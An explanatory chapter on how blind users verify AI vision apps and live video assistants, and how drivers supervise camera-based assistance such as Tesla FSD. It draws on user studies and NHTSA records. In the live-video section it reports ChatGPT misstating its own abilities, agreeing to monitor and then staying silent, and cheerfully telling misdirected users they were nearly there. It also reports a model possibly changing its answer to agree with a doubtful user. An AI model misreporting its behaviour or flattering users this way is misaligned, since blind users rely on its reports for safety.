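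Touch, sound and smell add evidence that doesn't come from the camera. One of Alharbi's participants could tell cans of beans, corn and tomatoes apart by shaking them. Another heard an app describe a package as "possibly ice pop or possibly ice cream bar" but could feel corn on the cob through the wrapping. A user may be able to tell two herbs apart by smell once the jars are open, but smell doesn't help with a sealed can.

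In *Understanding How Blind Users Handle Object Recognition Errors*, Hong and Kacorri (2024) measured how many errors people catch when they can handle the object. They sent 15 grocery products to the homes of 12 blind and low-vision people. The products included three kinds of crisps, two herbs, two coffees and several drinks. Participants heard what the products were, then picked them up one at a time in random order, photographed each one with an app and listened to the app's label. They then said whether the label was right and how sure they were. Each participant went through all the products twice, for a total of 30 trials.

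The app used an image classifier trained on photos of the same products that other blind people had taken. The app returned "Don't know" if the classifier's top probability was below 40% or if its probabilities were spread too widely across the products. Participants then took more photos until they got a label. Even with this safeguard, only 76% of the labels were right.

Participants caught 49% of the wrong labels on average. The paper calls a wrong label that the participant believed a "false positive", which may confuse readers who know the term as another name for a false alarm. Here it means a missed error. These are the average counts per person:

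| | Label was right | Label was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Participant believed it | 21.8 | 3.7 (the paper's "false positives") |
| Participant rejected it | 0.8 | 3.2 |

These averages imply that people believed about 96% of the right labels and 54% of the wrong ones. That gives a d′ of about 1.7 with a strong lean towards acceptance, so they were much like user A in the invented example at the start. Their checking helped, since 86% of the labels they believed were right, compared with 76% of all labels. About one in seven of the labels they believed was still wrong.

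Hong and Kacorri attribute the missed errors to products such as Coca-Cola and Diet Coke, whose cans have the same shape, texture and weight. Touch is good at catching errors between products that feel different. One participant easily noticed when the app confused diced tomatoes with chicken broth, because the broth was more liquid. But a classifier is more likely to confuse products that look alike, and these often feel alike too, so touch is probably least effective at catching the errors the tool makes most often.

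The app told one woman that both of her cans of LaCroix sparkling water were apricot. She knew that one was mango, so one label had to be wrong. She couldn't tell which, but she knew not to rely on either.

Going through the products again did not help participants catch more errors. They caught 51% in the first round and 46% in the second, a difference that chance could easily explain. They also decided faster the second time, in 4.2 seconds instead of 6.8. They had heard more labels by then, but that does not show which earlier ones were wrong. Some people became less sure of themselves because the app gave the same product a different name the second time.

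The participants' confidence was a poor guide to what they had missed. They were certain or very certain about roughly 90% of the right labels they believed and 84% of the wrong ones they believed. Eight of the 12 said afterwards that spotting the errors had not been difficult, a belief that gives people little reason to look for a better check.

The 49% is a rough figure because there were only 12 participants, and their results varied widely. Some had enough sight to help them, and all knew the list of possible products, an advantage nobody has in a shop. The classifier was also much less accurate than a good app is now, but a better model would not necessarily make people catch a larger share of its errors. The share might even fall if the remaining errors are mostly between products that look alike.

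In the interviews before the test, participants discussed 20 cases of a person regularly using a particular app. In nine, they said they never verified its output. One man said that if Seeing AI identified a bill he was holding as a five-dollar bill, he believed it.

### A new photo

In the same experiment, people took a new photo whenever the app said "Don't know", which happened 216 times. Most often they turned the object to show another side (119 times). They also moved the camera around the object (29), put the object somewhere else (23), changed their grip (17) or adjusted the distance (11). One person hid the background with a sheet of paper. In ten cases they changed nothing. Hong and Kacorri did not report which changes worked, but a single change was often not enough, since the app replied "Don't know" about twice in a row on average.

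A second photo taken to check an answer has to differ from the first, because the same glare in the same place is likely to produce the same mistake. Changing one thing at a time shows what caused the mistake. If the answer changes when the woman turns on a lamp, she can add low light to her failure guide. If she only wants to know whether the answer stays the same, she can change several things at once so that the two photos share fewer faults.

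Taking another photo often recovers missing information. In *Say It My Way*, the study of recorded exchanges with Be My AI, extra photos resolved 66% of the cases where the first one didn't show what the user needed or wasn't readable. Bottles could still be difficult to photograph. One woman tried many angles and distances and asked Be My AI how to improve the picture, but couldn't get a clear one.

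One of the six people interviewed for *Explainable AI for Blind and Low-Vision Users* (Sakib, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) takes three or four pictures from different angles and trusts the app if it identifies a bottle three times. This is a sensible test for a bottle but a weaker one for small print, because a model may misread the same digit in every photo, just as it can when software sends it the same question repeatedly.

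Sakib and colleagues also found that participants often blamed themselves for the tool's mistakes. One summed it up as "garbage in, garbage out". A user who thinks this way may keep photographing a label that the model can't read in any light. If two or three different photos don't settle the question, she would probably do better to try another kind of check.

Each new photo also sends more information to the company behind the app. One of Alharbi's participants asked a sighted parent where to point the camera to read the amount due on a utility bill without exposing the account number. The participant could reuse the advice because the amount was always in the same place on the page.

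### A follow-up question

Asking "Are you sure?" takes a few seconds and sometimes improves the answer. One person Sakib and colleagues interviewed liked being able to ask whether a shirt was really red and hear that, on a closer look, it was maroon. But a model may change its answer because the user sounded doubtful. In *Say It My Way*, Be My AI gave the price of a dog bed as $699.90. The user asked, "Does the price actually say $69.99?", and then got the right price. The researchers could not tell whether the model had examined the photo again or had just agreed with him.

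A model can also repeat a wrong answer when questioned. Be My AI described a white cane in one photo as a hiking pole, and gave the same answer when the cane's owner, one of Alharbi's participants, asked which of the two it was. So whether a model retracts or repeats an answer is not good evidence of whether the answer was right.

In the diary study, Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues found that people confirmed medicine doses by asking the tool follow-up questions, although its answers to follow-up questions were less reliable than the rest of its output.

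An open question, such as "What strength is on the box?", makes the tool less likely to simply agree with the user. The user can also ask about something she can feel. One participant in the study by Chen and colleagues said that if a model called a square medicine bottle round, he could detect the mistake by holding the bottle, and would then distrust that model. A correct answer about the shape is much weaker evidence that the model can be trusted, because a photo can show a bottle's shape clearly but its print badly.

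Users can sometimes test an answer by trying it out. One of Alharbi's participants asked Be My AI to read the extension number on an office phone, then called the number to see whether the phone would ring. The call went to the school counsellor instead. The wrong number would have sounded plausible however Be My AI had worded it, and testing it only wasted a call. This method works well for phone numbers but is unsafe for identifying medication, because taking the wrong tablet could cause serious harm.

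### A second model

Many users check one app against another, but this does not always show which output is right. TapTapSee and Seeing AI gave one of Alharbi's participants conflicting descriptions of a room. One mentioned a clock and the other a hat, so the participant was not sure that either object was there. Another participant noticed that Be My AI had listed the buttons on a grill in the wrong order, but could not check with Seeing AI because the buttons had symbols instead of words.

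Chen and colleagues tested whether software could make such comparisons easier. Their system collected nine descriptions of each picture, three each from GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Fifteen blind people, some with light perception, had up to four minutes per picture to point out claims that seemed unreliable. They heard a single description for three pictures, had a list of all nine for another three, and had a combined version for three more. The combined version merged the nine descriptions into one text and added a summary of where the models' descriptions agreed, where they disagreed and which details came from only one model.

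People flagged 0.53 claims per picture with a single description, 2.24 with the list and 2.62 with the combined version. Flagging more claims helps only if those claims are unreliable, so the researchers compared each one with the picture.

| Claims that participants flagged | One description | List of nine | Combined version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Really false | 7 | 42 | 63 |
| Speculation that the picture could not confirm | 11 | 27 | 28 |
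| False alarms | 5 | 17 | 13 |
| Opinions | 1 | 12 | 13 |
| Irrelevant comments | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Total | 24 | 101 | 118 |

If the first two rows count as true alarms, people raised 18 true and 5 false alarms with one description (78% true), and 91 true and 13 false alarms with the combined version (88% true). The extra suspicion was therefore mostly justified, unlike the suspicion caused by a general warning that makes people doubt everything.

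The improvement would probably be smaller in daily life, because Chen and colleagues chose hard pictures. They included a map, charts, poor photos taken by blind people, and questions of taste, on which people also disagree. Models' descriptions of a clear photo of a tin would differ less. Nine descriptions also contain more false claims than one, so people had more errors to find. The counts do not show what share of the errors people caught, so they are not directly comparable with Hong and Kacorri's 49%.

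Disagreement between descriptions prompted 97 of the 101 flags raised with the list and 112 of the 118 raised with the combined version. With only one description, people relied on weaker signs, such as hedging or a lack of detail. One woman judged a chart description very reliable because it contained no words like "perhaps", but it was among the descriptions with the most factual errors.

People who rely on disagreement between models may reject a correct detail because only some of the models mentioned it, as one participant did with a figure for Romania on the map. They also have no reason to question an error that all the models share.

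Comparing descriptions also takes effort. A screen reader reads text in order, so a listener has to remember the first description while hearing the ninth. Thirteen of the 15 participants said the list was too much to process, and eleven liked the summary best. Someone using two ordinary apps doesn't get a summary, but she can keep the comparison manageable by asking both apps the same narrow question.

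### Why agreement is not proof

Agreement between tools is stronger evidence that an answer is right when the tools don't make the same mistakes. Suppose two tools each misidentify 20% of products. If their errors are independent, both are right 80% × 80% = 64% of the time and both are wrong 4% of the time. If their wrong answers match in a quarter of the cases where both are wrong, they agree on a wrong answer 1% of the time. An answer they agree on is then right 64 times out of 65.

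Now suppose that the second tool repeats half of the first one's errors word for word, and that the two are never both wrong otherwise. Each is still wrong 20% of the time.

| Out of 1,000 products | Independent errors | Half of the errors shared |
|---|---|---|
| Both tools right | 640 | 700 |
| Both give the same wrong answer | 10 | 100 |
| Both wrong, with different answers | 30 | 0 |
| One right and one wrong | 320 | 200 |
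| Share of agreed answers that are right | 98.5% | 87.5% |

When two tools share errors, an answer they agree on is about eight times as likely to be wrong. They also agree more often, on 80% of products instead of 65%, so someone who looked only at how often the tools agreed would trust the less reliable pair more.

Agreement between two answers is weaker evidence when there are few possible answers. If the only plausible strengths are 100 mg and 200 mg, two wrong answers always match, so even with independent errors, the agreed answer is right only 640 times out of 680, or 94%.

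Real tools share errors for several reasons. Two apps may run on the same model under different names, or their models may have learned from similar data. If both apps receive the same photo, the same glare can affect both results. In the VizWiz test, three of the four models identified the badly framed pack of Sprite Zero as Pepsi. A second opinion is more useful when it comes from an app with a different model and is based on a new photo.

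A barcode is a better second source because a scanner looks up a product number instead of interpreting the picture. One of the people Sakib and colleagues interviewed scans a can's barcode first and, if the result is beans, checks whether the AI also describes beans. A misread label and a wrong barcode entry are unlikely to match. But the user has to find the barcode, and the product has to be in the database. One of Alharbi's participants, who often shopped at a Mexican grocery, described looking for a barcode for about six minutes before Seeing AI reported that it didn't recognise the product.

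### A sighted person

For important matters, many blind users turn to a person. The people Dey and colleagues interviewed used AI for low-stakes tasks such as drafting emails, but preferred people for medical and financial information and for navigation where a mistake could be serious. Two participants in *Say It My Way* relied on sighted helpers rather than AI for medicines. A participant in the study by Sakib and colleagues described giving up on the AI and calling a human volunteer when it behaved oddly with money or a document.

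Many respondents to the survey in *It's trained by non-disabled people* were less cautious and were willing to rely on AI even for medicine labels. People who agree to long interviews about trust may also be more careful than most, or may overstate how careful they are.

A person has several advantages over a second app. They can turn the box round, say which part they can't read, and look again when asked. They are also less likely to make the same mistakes as the first app, so their agreement with it is stronger evidence that the output is correct. But people make mistakes, and none of these studies measured how often a helper misreads a label. Tang, Abdolrahmani and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 blind screen-reader users for *Everyday Uncertainty* and found that they treated information from both AI and people as tentative. Earlier research cited in the paper found that remote volunteers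 may know little about blindness and that poor internet connections can disrupt the call.

The user can make a helper's reading more independent by not mentioning what the app said. The helper has to read the digits to answer "What strength does this say?" but can say yes to "Is this the 200 mg box?" after only a glance.

Privacy doesn't clearly favour either people or AI. Some survey respondents worried about embarrassment or about a helper copying down their details. One wrote, "If I ask a human, someone will know". Others thought that a person could pass the information to only a few people, while an AI service might make it available to more companies. The sensible choice depends on the document. A user might prefer an app for a letter about a personal matter and a trusted relative for a bank statement. Asking the pharmacist who dispensed a medicine reveals little, because they already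 know what it is.

### A sequence for a medicine label

The woman with the two boxes can combine these checks, but she can't rely on how many of them agree. Even if two apps made independent errors and were right 98.5% of the time when they agreed, their error rate would be far too high for tablets. Checks that use AI can't establish that a tablet is safe to take, only that something is wrong. If a pharmacist or a reliable sighted person is available, she should go straight to step 5. The first four steps are for when she has to wait for one.

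1. She leaves the tablets in their boxes and recalls what the pharmacist or doctor told her about the name, strength and dose. Any answer that conflicts with this is a reason to call the pharmacy.
2. She feels each box for Braille or for a mark that someone has added. Without either, touch can't tell her which strength she is holding.
3. She scans both barcodes. The two strengths should come up as different products. If a barcode brings up nothing, she has learned nothing about the medicine.
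4. She puts one box on a bare surface under a lamp, photographs the side with the strength and asks, "What name and strength are on this box, or is the photo too unclear to tell?" Then she does the same with the other box. If she has a second app with a different model, she repeats this with new photos.
5. She asks a pharmacist or a sighted person she trusts to read the name, strength and expiry date on each box, without telling them what the app said. If the readings conflict, she takes nothing until the pharmacist has settled it.
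6. She puts a rubber band round the 200 mg box straight away, while she still knows which one it is.

Photographing both boxes in step 4 uses the same method as the two cans of sparkling water. Suppose the app misreads each box 20% of the time, independently, and always answers either 100 mg or 200 mg. It reads both boxes correctly 64% of the time, reports the same strength for both 32% of the time and swaps them 4% of the time. She knows she has one of each, so hearing the same strength twice reveals a mistake. Reading the second box therefore exposes 32 of every 36 cases in which the app misreads at least one box.

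This check also catches a kind of error that repeated photos of one box would miss. If the app reads every 1 on these boxes as a 2, it will call the 100 mg box 200 mg however many times she photographs it, but it will also call the other box 200 mg, and the matching readings will show her that something is wrong. The check can't catch a swap, where the app gives each box the other's strength. At these rates, about 6% of the pairs that sound right are swapped, so she still needs step 5.

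If missing a dose would be dangerous, waiting for the next visit to the pharmacy isn't safe either. She should phone the pharmacy or an urgent medical advice line at once, and use a video call if someone needs to read the box.

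## Supervising live video and driver assistance

The woman can leave her two boxes of tablets on the table for as long as the checks take. If she walks to the pharmacy with a live video assistant, the scene changes before she can check the assistant's output, and a driver using automatic steering has even less time. Both have to decide before setting out whether the tool suits the conditions, and keep judging whether it still does. They also have to work out what it means when the tool reports nothing for a long time.

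### What silence means

When a tool is silent, there may be nothing to report, the tool may have missed something, or it may not be watching at all. How much silence should reassure the user depends on the share of hazards the tool announces. If a share r of corridors contain an obstacle, and the tool announces a share a of obstacles and never raises a false alarm, the chance of an obstacle after silence is

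r(1 − a)/(1 − ra)

Suppose one corridor in 20 contains an obstacle. The announcement rates below are invented.

| Situation | Obstacles announced | Chance of an obstacle after silence |
|---|---|---|
| Good light | 90% | 0.5% |
| Strong glare | 30% | 3.6% |
| Tool that speaks only when asked | 0% | 5% |

The user hears the same silence in all three situations. If the tool gives warnings unprompted, silence in good light makes an obstacle ten times less likely. If it speaks only when asked, silence is no evidence either way. A blind user can easily mistake one kind of tool for the other, because the tool may describe its own behavior incorrectly.

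### Eight people and ChatGPT's live video

*Probing the Gaps in ChatGPT Live Video Chat for Real-World Assistance* (Chang, Natalie and colleagues, 2025) studied a feature that lets people talk to ChatGPT about what their phone's camera is showing. Six of the eight participants were blind and two had low vision. Four of the nine tasks involved objects, such as sorting spray bottles by scent or finding the chocolate bar with the most cocoa. In the other five, participants looked for an umbrella in a room, stairs or a lift, and a sheltered bench outdoors, and asked for descriptions of a building's interior and of a pickup point for a driver. Two researchers accompanied each person and stepped in when necessary. Participants didn't have to finish every task, so the study is better evidence of how the tool fails than of how often it fails.

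ChatGPT did well when the scene was still and the answer was in view. It identified the bar with 70% cocoa, and it told one man to tilt a label away from the light to reduce glare. Live video has an advantage over a single photo because the user can correct the camera's aim during the conversation.

ChatGPT did badly when participants wanted it to monitor the video. All eight tried to get continuous descriptions, and none succeeded. One man asked it to tell him when it could read the main label on a spice bottle as he rotated it. It agreed, then stayed silent through a full turn. When another man suggested that it would describe new things only if he asked, ChatGPT replied that it could describe what it saw as he moved. It then described one view and said nothing more as he panned the camera. One woman asked "Do you see the umbrella?" eighteen times before she found it.

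ChatGPT's directions were mostly wrong or unclear. It told one participant there was a staircase behind her when there was none. It told another that the lift should be behind a door, and when she asked how it knew, it said it had assumed this from typical building layouts. It also lost track of where people had been and whether they had turned round. Participants in *Say It My Way* likewise tended to trust Be My AI less for locating things than for other tasks.

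ChatGPT's cheerful tone made these errors harder to notice. It told people they were almost there when it had misdirected them. The app displayed a warning against using it for live navigation, but the warning disappeared quickly and screen readers couldn't read it out.

Participants got more from the tool when they combined it with other evidence. ChatGPT directed a woman with some sight in one eye towards a bright area, and she reached the building's entrance by following the light and listening for people coming in. In hallways, people with canes seldom asked about obstacles the cane could find, and asked about signs and lifts instead. Relying on the cane for obstacles is sensible because missing a step can cause a fall, which is worse than losing time over a missed sign.

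ChatGPT stayed silent throughout because its voice mode worked in turns, replying only after the user finished speaking. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026) describes a newer voice model that decides many times a second whether to speak, listen or interrupt. But it didn't support video when OpenAI released it in July, and Thurrott (2026) reported that video conversations still used the turn-based models. Users therefore shouldn't assume that an assistant with a more natural voice has become better at watching video and alerting them.

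She can find out with a short test. She stands still at home, asks the assistant to speak up when it sees a door, and slowly points the camera at one. If it stays silent, she knows to treat it as a tool that only answers questions. If it speaks, she has learned only that it noticed one door in good light.

### Faster assistants and smart glasses

For *Sighted by Default*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 blind and low-vision people. One had tried almost the same test and got no reaction. Thirteen described difficulty with the last few metres of a journey, when a navigation app announces that they have arrived but can't identify which of 20 shops is the right one.

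The researchers then built an assistant for these situations and compared it with Be My AI, which works from photos, and Doubao, a Chinese app with live video. Nine people each used all three tools for six walking routes and three object searches, making 243 trials.

| | New assistant | Doubao | Be My AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directions that matched the best route | 80.1% | 64.5% | 28.6% |
| Responses that correctly identified the object | 94.2% | 88.7% | 30.8% |
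| Typical (median) delay | 2.8 s | 2.3 s | 7.4 s |
| Delay exceeded by one reply in 20 | 7.9 s | 7.6 s | 13.9 s |

At a slow walk of one metre per second, a person covers nearly three metres during the new assistant's typical delay and about eight during its longer delays. A correct warning about a step may therefore arrive after the person has reached it. One interviewee wanted obstacle warnings to be accurate "to half a second", but none of these tools came close to that.

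People reached the target in time in 88.9% of trials with the new assistant and 80.3% with Doubao, a difference that could be due to chance. The new assistant's success rate was higher than the accuracy of its directions, so people evidently recovered from some wrong turns. They can do that when looking for a shop, but a single wrong direction at a kerb could cause an accident. The researchers were testing their own system, with only nine people.

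Their assistant rates its confidence in each claim before speaking. It states confident claims directly, hedges uncertain ones that matter ("I think there might be an object to your right") and leaves out other uncertain ones. This keeps the speech short, but silence can then also mean that the assistant detected something and left it out as uncertain. The assistant can also say, "I cannot clearly identify this." This is much more useful than silence to a user on the move, because she then knows to rely on her cane.

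Smart glasses leave both hands free and point the camera wherever the wearer's head is facing. *Smart Glasses for Ubiquitous Computing* (2026), a survey, describes a test of the LifeInsight system in which 13 blind and low-vision people each attempted six everyday scenarios. They succeeded in 63 of 78 attempts (81%). That rate is high enough for reading a menu but much too low for deciding whether a road is clear.

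Wearing the camera on glasses doesn't solve the other problems. Zhao and colleagues tried to run their assistant on AI glasses, but the usable video was too poor for reliable recognition, and the wearer had to choose menu items by pointing at them on a display. *(Computer) Vision in Action* (2026), which compares a voice agent with a human helper on a video call, cites earlier field studies finding that such agents still often fail at real tasks.

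### What stops a car's camera from seeing

Driver assistance systems steer, brake and keep their distance from other vehicles while a person supervises. Some use only cameras, so a poor picture affects everything they do. Low sun can saturate the part of the picture that contains the car ahead. Fog, smoke and dust scatter light, so a vehicle has to be closer before it stands out from its background. In the dark, an unlit object may not show up until the headlights reach it. Dirt on the camera, or on the glass in front of it, hides the same area in every frame until someone cleans it off. Radar uses radio waves, which fog and dust affect much less, but it gives a coarser picture.

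A car can correct some of these problems with wipers for ordinary rain, headlights for darkness and exposure adjustments for bright light. The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), mentions these measures in a 2026 letter to Tesla, *Information Request ID EA26002-01*, and is investigating what happens when such measures aren't enough.

What the driver can see is a useful but imperfect guide to what the camera can see. Thick fog affects both, but a driver with sunglasses and a lowered visor may see well while the sun shines straight into the lens. A smear in front of the camera may also be far from the driver's line of sight.

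### The investigation of Tesla

NHTSA opened an investigation into Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) in October 2024, after four crashes in which cars were using it in conditions such as sun glare, fog and airborne dust. One of the crashes killed a pedestrian. FSD steers and controls speed but requires the driver to supervise. Tesla began moving from radar and cameras to cameras alone in mid-2021, and introduced software meant to detect when the cameras' view had deteriorated and warn the driver.

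By March 2026 the investigation covered nine crashes, with one death and one injury. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports that in the crashes the regulator had reviewed, the software failed to detect common conditions that impaired its view, or gave no alert until immediately before impact. Tesla's records showed more crashes in similar conditions, and in each, FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Tesla estimated that a later update to the warning software might have affected three of the nine crashes.

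A late alert is nearly useless because of the distance a car covers before it stops:

distance = v × t + v²/(2a)

Here v is the speed, t is the time before the driver brakes and a is the deceleration, about 7 metres per second squared on a dry road. At 60 km/h, a driver who brakes after 1.5 seconds stops in about 45 metres. One who looks up from a phone and brakes after 4 seconds needs about 87 metres. If fog hides everything beyond 80 metres, only the attentive driver can stop in time for a stationary car. At 100 km/h even the attentive driver needs about 97 metres, so an alert from a camera that also sees only 80 metres would come too late.

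On 18 March 2026 NHTSA upgraded the case to an Engineering Analysis, which Electrek (2026) describes as the last step before the agency closes a case or pushes for a recall. NHTSA (2026) estimates that the analysis covers 3,203,754 vehicles.

In the July letter, NHTSA wrote that drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that FSD's view was impaired or that they had to intervene. It asked why Tesla had changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow in 2024 and removed its chime. It also asked Tesla to explain public statements, including Elon Musk's claim that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions" and a company post saying FSD could drive in whiteout conditions.

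The case was still open in August, when NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) gave Tesla until 23 September to answer eight of the letter's 24 requests, including those about driver alerts and measures to reduce false alarms. NHTSA's documents describe the defect as alleged. Nine crashes don't show whether FSD is more dangerous in fog than an unaided driver, because that comparison would require the distance FSD cars have driven in fog and the crash rate of other cars in fog. The count may also be too low, because gaps in Tesla's data prevented Tesla from identifying crashes consistently. But the crashes show that a driver can't treat the absence of an alert as evidence that the cameras can see.

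### Telling drivers about failures in advance

In *The evolution of mental model, trust and acceptance of adaptive cruise control in relation to initial information*, Beggiato and Krems (2013) tested how an initial description of adaptive cruise control affects drivers. The system keeps a set distance from the vehicle ahead, but its sensors can't handle every situation. The researchers divided 51 people into three groups. One group read a correct description, another an idealised version that left out the problems, and the third a version that included problems that would never occur. Everyone then drove with the same system on a 56-kilometre simulated motorway route three times over six weeks.

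Trust grew steadily among drivers who had read the correct description. It also grew among those who had read about imaginary problems, though from a lower starting point. Among those who had read the idealised description, trust and acceptance kept falling. Failures evidently damaged trust less when drivers expected them, which gives manufacturers a commercial reason to be frank about a system's limits.

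With experience, all three groups' beliefs about the system moved towards the correct description. But problems that drivers had read about but never encountered tended to drop out of their mental models. This is harmless if the problem is imaginary, but a real, rare one could also fade, such as a camera blinded by low sun on one stretch of road in October. So one explanation when the customer collects the car is probably not enough, and a reminder on the first foggy morning would be better timed.

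The simulator also let people discover the system's failures safely. A driver who believes a car can operate in all conditions has about the same information as the group given the idealised description, but may crash the first time the car meets a condition it can't handle.

### Displays of uncertainty

A car can also show drivers how well it can currently drive itself. In *Presenting system uncertainty in automotive UIs for supporting trust calibration in autonomous driving* (2013), Helldin, Falkman and colleagues put 59 Swedish drivers in a simulated self-driving car in snow. One group saw a continuous display of this ability, and the other didn't. When drivers had to take over, those with the display did so faster on average. They also trusted the car less, although they spent more time looking at things other than the road.

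Helldin and colleagues interpret this as a benefit, because drivers could do other things without losing safety, but that depends on the display being right. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the software often didn't detect that its view was impaired, and a display based on the same software would have kept showing that all was well. Drivers who had learned to look away until the display changed would then be in more danger than drivers who had no display and kept watching the road.

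In *Automation transparency*, Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues (2019) found that showing drivers how uncertain the car was had a different drawback: it increased their workload and interfered with a visual search task they were doing in a simulator. The uncertainty appeared as a stylised heartbeat and a number. The display also helped drivers match their trust to the situation and take over more safely, and they adjusted where they looked as the uncertainty changed. In a car that requires constant supervision, interference with other tasks matters little, but the display could be a serious problem if it draws the driver's eyes from the road.

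An audible alarm reaches a driver who is looking elsewhere, but people learn to ignore one that often sounds needlessly. Suppose the cameras' view is dangerously poor for one minute in every 1,000. An alarm that catches 95% of those minutes and sounds in 1% of the other minutes will give about ten false alarms for each real one. A stricter alarm might catch 70% of the dangerous minutes and sound in 0.1% of the others. About four in ten of its alarms would then be real, but it would miss 30% of the dangerous minutes.

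A reasonable compromise is to show a small visual sign for mild doubt and sound a chime for serious doubt, both early enough for the driver to slow down. Without a chime, a yellow symbol is likely to be noticed mainly by people who are already looking at the screen. Tesla may have had good evidence for removing the sound, such as many false alarms.

### A routine for walking and driving

The tool can fail without giving a warning or showing anything unusual on its display, so the routine below starts by checking the conditions and treats the tool's warnings as a late sign of trouble. The routine is based on the failures above, but nobody has tested it as a whole.

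| | Walking with a live video assistant | Driving with camera-based assistance |
|---|---|---|
| Don't rely on it if | The task is crossing a road, finding a platform edge or detecting steps; it is dark; the connection is poor | There is fog, smoke, thick dust or heavy snow; low sun is ahead; the camera or the glass in front of it is dirty; the driver is drowsy |
| Test before starting | Ask it to announce a known door, then time its answer to a simple question | Clean the glass and cameras, and look for a camera warning |
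| Signs that it is getting worse | Slower answers, the same description after a turn, "should be" or "usually", a request to look at something, a conflict with cane or hearing | Late braking, drifting in the lane, a vehicle ahead missing from the display, any message about visibility, difficulty seeing the road unaided |
| Safe fallback | Stop away from traffic, use the cane or guide dog, ask a passer-by or call a sighted helper | Take over at once, slow down, and leave the road if visibility is too poor |

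Drowsiness is in the table because a tired driver supervises poorly, even when the car makes the journey easier. NHTSA (2025) told Tesla it was concerned that a new feature would encourage drowsy drivers to turn on FSD, although Tesla's manuals require drivers to stay attentive and keep their hands on the wheel.

One sign is enough to start the fallback. Waiting for a second sign makes sense when the tool is identifying a can of soup, but a driver at 60 km/h covers 17 metres every second. The driver also shouldn't turn the system back on as soon as the message disappears. A lorry may be blocking the sun for a moment, and the glare will return when it moves.

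The fallbacks differ because stopping is usually safe on a pavement and often dangerous on a road. The woman on her way to the pharmacy can wait by a wall until someone tells her which door it is. A driver who stops in a foggy lane may be hit from behind, so it is better to drive manually, slowly enough to stop within the distance they can see, and then wait at the next exit or car park.
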